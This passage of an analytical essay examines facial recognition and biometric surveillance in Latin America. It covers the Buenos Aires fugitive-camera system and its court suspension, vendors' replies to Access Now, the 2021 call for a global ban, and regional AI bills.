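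The 2021 report returned to the subject with examples. Argentine authorities tried Hikvision thermal cameras at Retiro railway station in Buenos Aires and used Dahua's at Ezeiza and on two bus lines. IPVM tested Hikvision's cameras and found them highly inaccurate. Hair over the forehead was enough to hide a person's temperature. IPVM also found that the bus installation broke industry standards and Dahua's own instructions. Ecuador, with help from the Inter-American Development Bank, used software called Distancia2 on existing street cameras to measure how far apart people stood.

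These cases support Arroyo's explanation better than the crime cases do. Thermal cameras that can't measure temperature reliably are of little use against a virus, and a quick trial would have revealed the problem. But governments everywhere were buying in a hurry in early 2020, so these cases are weaker evidence about Latin America in particular.

### What the report recommended

Pisanu, Arroyo and their co-authors asked governments to:

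- ban biometric technology for mass surveillance;
- assess the effect on human rights before buying or using any biometric surveillance system;
- refuse to buy from companies with a poor human rights record;
- publish the documents behind their purchases, and stop citing public safety as a reason for secrecy;
- consult civil society regularly;
- compensate or otherwise help people whose rights surveillance has violated.

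The 2021 report asked companies to answer questions about their products, investigate the harm they might do, publish transparency reports and provide remedies for abuses the companies had helped to cause. It also asked journalists to demand evidence that the systems work.

The rule about poor records would be the hardest to apply. The report describes human rights complaints against all nine of the main suppliers it profiles, so a government that followed the rule strictly would exclude much of the market. The government would also have to know who made the product. Buenos Aires could appear to comply by checking only Danaide, even though someone else made the algorithm. Governments would first have to publish the contracts, including the name of the original manufacturer.

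### The companies' replies

In 2022 Arroyo's colleagues at Access Now followed up. They and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which records companies' responses to such complaints, wrote to the manufacturers and resellers. Nine of 23 companies replied, according to Access Now's *Remote biometric surveillance in Latin America* (2023). The count is slightly uncertain because Access Now quotes an answer from Dahua, which the Centre's *Access Now raises concerns about the sale of surveillance technologies* lists as not having responded. Access Now then offered interviews, but 16 companies, including Danaide, ignored the offer, according to its *What will it take for mass surveillance tech companies to respond* (2022).

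Some companies disputed the label. Cellebrite said it sold "digital intelligence solutions". IDEMIA denied having any surveillance technology in the three countries and said its systems there did forensic identification. That denial is hard to reconcile with a January 2019 post in which Argentina's Federal Police showed IDEMIA's Morpho Face Detective, a tool for identifying people in crowds, at Retiro station.

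The Brazilian companies Oi and Intelbras said that responsibility lay with the customer. Intelbras added that it had no connection with the actions of Dahua, which owns 10% of Intelbras and has a representative on its board. IBM and NEC gave fuller answers and cited human rights commitments, but IBM did not explain how it checks its customers, and NEC did not mention a channel for reporting abuses.

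RC International, the reseller at Ezeiza, gave the most informative reply. Its director, Alan Rozenblum, confirmed in *Respuesta a CIEDH* (2022) that the company had sold AnyVision's facial recognition product in Argentina. He said the system ran on an internal network, RC International could not see the data, and the customer alone decided who went on the watchlist. The software could blur bystanders in stored clips and ignored anyone not on the list. He believed the state was responsible for supervising its use.

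This argument has some merit, because a private reseller shouldn't be able to browse a police watchlist, and giving it access to prevent abuse would create a new privacy problem. But the software still searches everyone, because it has to compare each passer-by's face with the list before it can ignore them.

Access Now judged the replies against the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Under these principles, a company should try to prevent harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to the harm. Access Now concluded that most replies were too general to show that the companies were trying to prevent such harm, and that several suggested they were not.

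That seems right, because a seller can best prevent harm before the sale, when it can ask what law governs the system and refuse a customer who can't name one. Cellebrite announced in 2020 and 2021 that it would stop selling to China, Hong Kong, Russia and Belarus, so at least one of these companies could turn customers away when it chose to.

Later research suggests that the market has become no easier to inspect. Derechos Digitales reported in 2025 that governments in the region still mostly bought surveillance systems in secret. In August 2026, SocialTIC's *Intrusive intelligence*, a study of tools that security forces use to extract and analyse communications data, described a market of "extraordinary proportions" that governments rarely regulate adequately. Those tools are closer to Cellebrite's products than to street cameras. Human rights groups also remained concerned about Argentina,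 and Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) covers the country's expanding use of mass surveillance.

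## The demand for a ban and the laws that permit facial recognition

In 2021, Arroyo and her co-authors asked governments to ban biometric technology for mass surveillance. Buenos Aires, Brasília and Uruguay were already seeking to authorise facial recognition for "public security", according to the summary of an Access Now post dated 16 December 2020 and listed under Arroyo's name. In the post, Access Now complained that governments wanted to "make it official" instead of banning it. It called the systems invasive and harmful, and urged civil society to fight back.

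Buenos Aires began using its system in 2019 under a ministerial resolution. Leandro Ucciferri of ADC, the Argentine partner in the 2021 report, objected in El Cronista's *El polémico plan del Gobierno que usa cámaras para reconocer delincuentes* that neither the country nor the city had a law providing for biometric identification. He said nearly all of Argentina's biometric systems came from decrees or ministerial resolutions. The city legislature later addressed part of his complaint by passing Law 6.339, which gave the search for fugitives a statutory basis.

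Critics can, without contradiction, complain that a system has no law behind it and also oppose a law that would permit it. Human rights law generally requires a restriction on privacy to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and a statute satisfies only the first requirement. Someone who thinks that scanning every passenger in a station is disproportionate has no reason to change their mind because a legislature approved it. They may worry more, since a statute is harder to undo than a minister's resolution. Officials in Buenos Aires could fairly reply that no law permitting the cameras would have satisfied these critics.

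### The 2021 call for a ban

Access Now gave its full reasons on 7 June 2021, in an open letter calling for a worldwide ban. According to Coda Story, it convened the coalition behind the letter. It drafted the text with Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, European Digital Rights, the Internet Freedom Foundation and IDEC, which had won its case against ViaQuatro a month earlier. Access Now counted over 175 organisations, activists and researchers supporting the call, while LRWC (2021), a lawyers' group that signed it, counted 179 signatories from 55 countries. The letter lists only organisations as its drafters, so it is unclear whether Arroyo contributed.

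Access Now's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021) mainly targets identification, the search for one face among many, in publicly accessible places and places people cannot avoid. The ban would bind companies as well as governments, and would cover parks, schools, workplaces, stations and stadiums. It would also cover software that infers gender or emotion. Unlocking a phone with one's face is not the main concern, though the letter warns that verification systems can create large databases that someone could later reuse for surveillance.

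The proposed ban would cover even systems that anonymise their data or process faces only inside the camera. It would therefore have made ViaQuatro's doors illegal even if everything the company told the court was true, and nobody would have needed to argue about how long the software held a face in memory.

The letter is less clear about recorded footage. Detectives might, for example, compare a frame from a video of a murder with police photographs. The letter does not discuss this kind of search separately from live surveillance of crowds. But the signatories also asked lawmakers to exclude the results of these technologies as evidence for prosecuting or detaining people, which could make such a search much less useful. They did not discuss how this would hinder criminal investigations.

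The signatories argued that no technical or legal safeguard could fully remove the threat. They said better accuracy would not help because it would make the systems more effective at surveillance. They also argued that people behave less freely if they think a camera might identify them. This seems right, and rules about what police may do after a match would have difficulty fixing the problem, because someone on the way to a protest can't see whether the police are following those rules.

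The signatories' other main argument was that officials will find new uses for a system once it exists, and that oversight cannot prevent this. Whether that is true depends much more on the country and its institutions. The signatories also asserted that any benefits would "always be vastly outweighed" by the harm, but did not try to measure the benefits. They said police already had enough people and technology to keep the public safe, which many residents of Brazilian or Ecuadorian cities would probably dispute.

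A moratorium would suspend the technology while governments gathered evidence and held a public debate. The signatories rejected this because they thought more investigation would only confirm that the technology was incompatible with human rights. Their position is reasonable for someone who objects on principle to identification in public places, but it is weaker as a prediction about evidence, since they assumed the results of studies that nobody has done.

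Access Now has been more flexible in practice. According to its *Civil society to Biden administration*, it joined over 40 organisations in asking the US government for a federal moratorium, which it called a step in the right direction while still supporting a full ban. In September 2023 it signed a letter, published in Statewatch's *Global call to stop facial recognition surveillance*, that supporters of either a ban or a moratorium could sign. The letter asked police, other authorities and companies to immediately stop using the technology in public places.

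### Buenos Aires

Buenos Aires launched its fugitive recognition system in April 2019. About 300 cameras, many of them in the transport network, compared passing faces with a national list of people wanted by the courts. The deputy mayor said police could now work more efficiently, according to Chatham House.

That year two police officers stopped Guillermo Ibarrola at Retiro, the city's main bus terminal, because the system had identified him as responsible for a robbery. He spent six days in detention for a crime he had not committed, as Garay (2019) recounts, and said afterwards that it could have ruined his life and his family's.

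The wanted man was another Guillermo Ibarrola, and the warrant record contained the wrong man's identity number. The software therefore seems to have worked as intended by finding the person whose details were on the list, and a more accurate algorithm would have led to the same arrest. An officer who checked Ibarrola's identity card might also have arrested him, but few people have their cards checked on an ordinary day, while the cameras scan everyone who passes. The cameras make a database error that might have done no harm for years much more likely to lead to an arrest.

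The case is weaker evidence that safeguards can't work. Officials could have compared Ibarrola's fingerprints or other details with the suspect's within hours. The mistake in the record explains why police stopped him, but the police and the courts were at fault for holding him for six days.

Human Rights Watch separately found that the list included children accused of crimes. In October 2020 it asked the city to remove them, suspend facial recognition and publish verifiable statistics on how well the system worked, according to MercoPress (2020).

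O.D.I.A., an Argentine group that works on technology law, sued the city over both the 2019 resolution and Law 6.339. According to a brief that Derechos Digitales filed in support of O.D.I.A.'s appeal, the first judge dismissed the case at the outset, finding no real dispute to decide and doubting both the group's right to sue and the harm it alleged. Harm is often hard to prove in surveillance cases, because people may not know that a camera has scanned them. ADC sued the city separately and lost on 23 March 2022, when the city's highest court narrowly refused to hear its case.

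Few people at the time expected the system to stop. That March, Arroyo took part in a discussion where ADC's speaker said the organisation wanted a total ban or extremely limited use, but added, "This is not happening and is not going to happen" (ADC (2022)).

A judge in O.D.I.A.'s case suspended the system the next month, after evidence emerged that the city had requested biometric data from the national identity register on millions of people, far more than were on the wanted list. The city denied misusing the data and said it had other lawful reasons for the requests. In September 2022 another judge held that the city had operated the system unconstitutionally because it had not set up the oversight its own law required.

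Law 6.339, which Access Now had opposed, helped to stop the cameras because it set requirements that a court could check, and the city had broken them. But nobody enforced these requirements until an outside group sued, and the cameras ran for about three years before a judge suspended them.

On 20 April 2022, days after the suspension, Access Now published another post that appears on Arroyo's profile. In the headline, Access Now said that Buenos Aires and São Paulo had suspended facial recognition and asked what the rest of Latin America was waiting for. Both suspensions were provisional court orders against particular systems and did not bind other governments.

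In February 2024 a court kept the Buenos Aires system off because there was no agreement on how to audit it, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. Brodersen (2025), in *Reconocimiento facial*, reported that the suspension was still in force at the end of 2025, but that several Argentine provinces were introducing similar systems.

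The federal government has moved in the same direction as the provinces. In 2024 the security ministry under Patricia Bullrich created an artificial intelligence unit to fight crime. Its tasks include using facial recognition on security cameras to find wanted people. CELE, a research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, objected to the secrecy around purchases of such technology, which it said officials had used to profile academics, journalists, politicians and activists, according to Biometric Update's *Argentina's plan to fight crime with AI draws concerns from rights groups*.

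In August 2026 Amnesty International examined Argentina's surveillance purchases alongside government policies to curtail and repress protest. Its report also covers the responsibilities of Clearview AI, a US company that searches billions of face photographs collected from the internet. These searches can include people who are on neither a warrant list nor a national identity register.

### The case for regulated use

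A system like the one in Buenos Aires has a better justification than most surveillance because it looks for people whom a court has already ordered police to arrest, some of them dangerous. Supporters can also point to Brasília, where authorities used facial recognition to identify people who had stormed federal buildings in January 2023. The letter's signatories wanted to protect democratic protest, but a complete ban would also make it harder to identify people who attack democratic institutions, as the Brasília rioters did.

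Voters may also want facial recognition. Regional analysts describe a "chronic public security crisis" in Latin America, and the public appears to accept the safety argument for the technology, according to Chatham House. Public support makes a ban less likely to pass, even though it doesn't make a system proportionate.

Arrest figures alone would add little to this case, partly because police might have caught some of the fugitives anyway. Human Rights Watch's request for verifiable statistics was therefore reasonable even for people who support the cameras.

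Caeiro, writing for Chatham House, found the arguments for a ban compelling but thought that bans were not really up for debate in the region. Caeiro instead proposed a moratorium, followed by use under strict rules and with specific authorisation. Governments would need internal and external oversight, a way to get redress after a false match or discrimination, public data on accuracy and bias, and a public debate before any new deployment. Caeiro conceded that this would test local institutions, but argued that "no safeguards would be a worse outcome than some safeguards".

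Supporters of a ban reply that the region's institutions are not ready to enforce such rules, and Buenos Aires is good evidence for their view. The city is rich by regional standards and has an active press and organisations able to sue, yet it ran its cameras without the oversight its law required. A smaller city with fewer lawyers would probably do worse. Unenforced rules may even be worse than none, because they let a mayor claim that the system is regulated.

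A ban is easier to check than a limit on use, although a police force that ignores an audit requirement might also ignore a ban. To show that a ban has been broken, an inspector has to establish only that the software is running. To check a rule that police may search only for fugitives, the inspector would need the watchlist, the search logs and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

The two proposals would have similar effects if the conditions for ending a moratorium were demanding. In Buenos Aires, a court imposed something like a moratorium when it switched the system off and then refused to allow it back without an audit. This kept the cameras off for more than three years without any legislature agreeing to a ban. If the city passes its audit, Caeiro's proposal would allow the cameras under strict rules, while Access Now would still want them off.

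### AI bills and laws

Legislators are now also using general laws on artificial intelligence to decide when to allow facial recognition. None of the items under Arroyo's name concerns such a law, so the views here are Access Now's. In *Regulatory Mapping on Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, Giandana Gigena (2024) reviewed bills in eight countries as of December 2023 and set out the organisation's position on each.

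Many of these bills follow the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. The Act forbids police to identify people remotely in public places in real time, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. CELS, Derechos Digitales and Fundación Vía Libre (2025) warned that copying the European approach would enable remote biometric identification in Latin America, including for counterterrorism. They were concerned that a ban with exceptions also permits police to use the technology in the excepted cases, in countries where no statute may have permitted it before.

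The Chilean bill that Access Now reviewed classed remote biometric identification in public places, whether live or from recordings, as an unacceptable risk. But the bill allowed it where strictly necessary to find, identify or prosecute anyone suspected of any offence in the penal code. Police could therefore have used facial recognition to look for a suspected shoplifter. Giandana Gigena objected that the wording gave authorities too much leeway and could legitimise facial recognition in public for crime prevention. The government introduced its own AI bill in 2024, so this wording is mainly useful as an example of how exceptions can undermine a ban.

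Brazil's bill 2338/2023 was the most thorough in the review. It would prohibit some uses as excessive risks and permit high-risk uses, including biometric identification, under conditions such as impact assessments. In July 2024 the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a Brazilian coalition of digital rights groups, called the bill a good guide but asked for a ban on facial recognition in public security and criminal justice, according to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*.

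The bill the Senate passed in December 2024 forbids real-time identification in public places, with exceptions that include finding missing people and carrying out arrest warrants. A system like the one in Buenos Aires exists mainly to carry out arrest warrants, a use the bill would permit but the 2021 letter would forbid. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which could change the exceptions.

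Peru's Congress passed Law 31814 in July 2023 to promote the use of AI for economic and social development. It includes the principle that AI must not infringe people's privacy, but the law itself has no specific rule on identifying people in the street. A person scanned by a camera in Lima would find it difficult to enforce such a general principle.

The law left the details to regulations, which the government issued in September 2025. The regulations classify uses of AI by risk and prohibit some of them, an approach Access Now had already rejected. Access Now was invited to help with recommendations for the regulations, but had received no response or concrete feedback by the time of its review.

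Some other bills in the review were further from the ban. An Argentine bill would have let even "unacceptable" systems operate if someone took suitable steps to reduce the risk. Uruguay's bill allowed emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as long as people were told about it, which might have permitted advertising screens like ViaQuatro's with a notice beside them. Costa Rica's bill 23.919 came closer to the letter's aim by stating as a principle that AI should not serve mass surveillance, but it left the classification of risks to later regulations.

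Access Now objects that all risk-based laws treat rights as something to trade against innovation. In *Guía esencial para una ley de inteligencia artificial*, Giandana Gigena argues that the mere possibility of infringing fundamental rights is reason enough not to use a system. Taken literally, this would rule out far more than street cameras, since almost any system that handles personal data might infringe someone's privacy. Elsewhere, the guide takes a less absolute position and recommends that lawmakers prohibit systems whose risk to rights is "excessive or disproportionate", which requires someone to judge how large the risk is.

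The 2024 review also accepts biometric identification in places with private or restricted access if there are adequate safeguards. The 2021 letter would forbid surveillance in some of these places, including workplaces and housing developments. Access Now's position is more convincing as a claim about particular uses than as a rejection of weighing risks altogether. A legislature could assess risks case by case for most AI and still conclude that searching every face in a street is never proportionate.

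Argentina's Congress has also received bills on facial recognition itself. A 2025 bill (Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, 2025) would set principles and guarantees for using the technology nationwide. Another, the Chamber's *Ley de Protección de Datos Biométricos y Regulación del Reconocimiento Facial*, has the stated aims of protecting privacy, equality and freedom of movement, and promoting a biometric industry.
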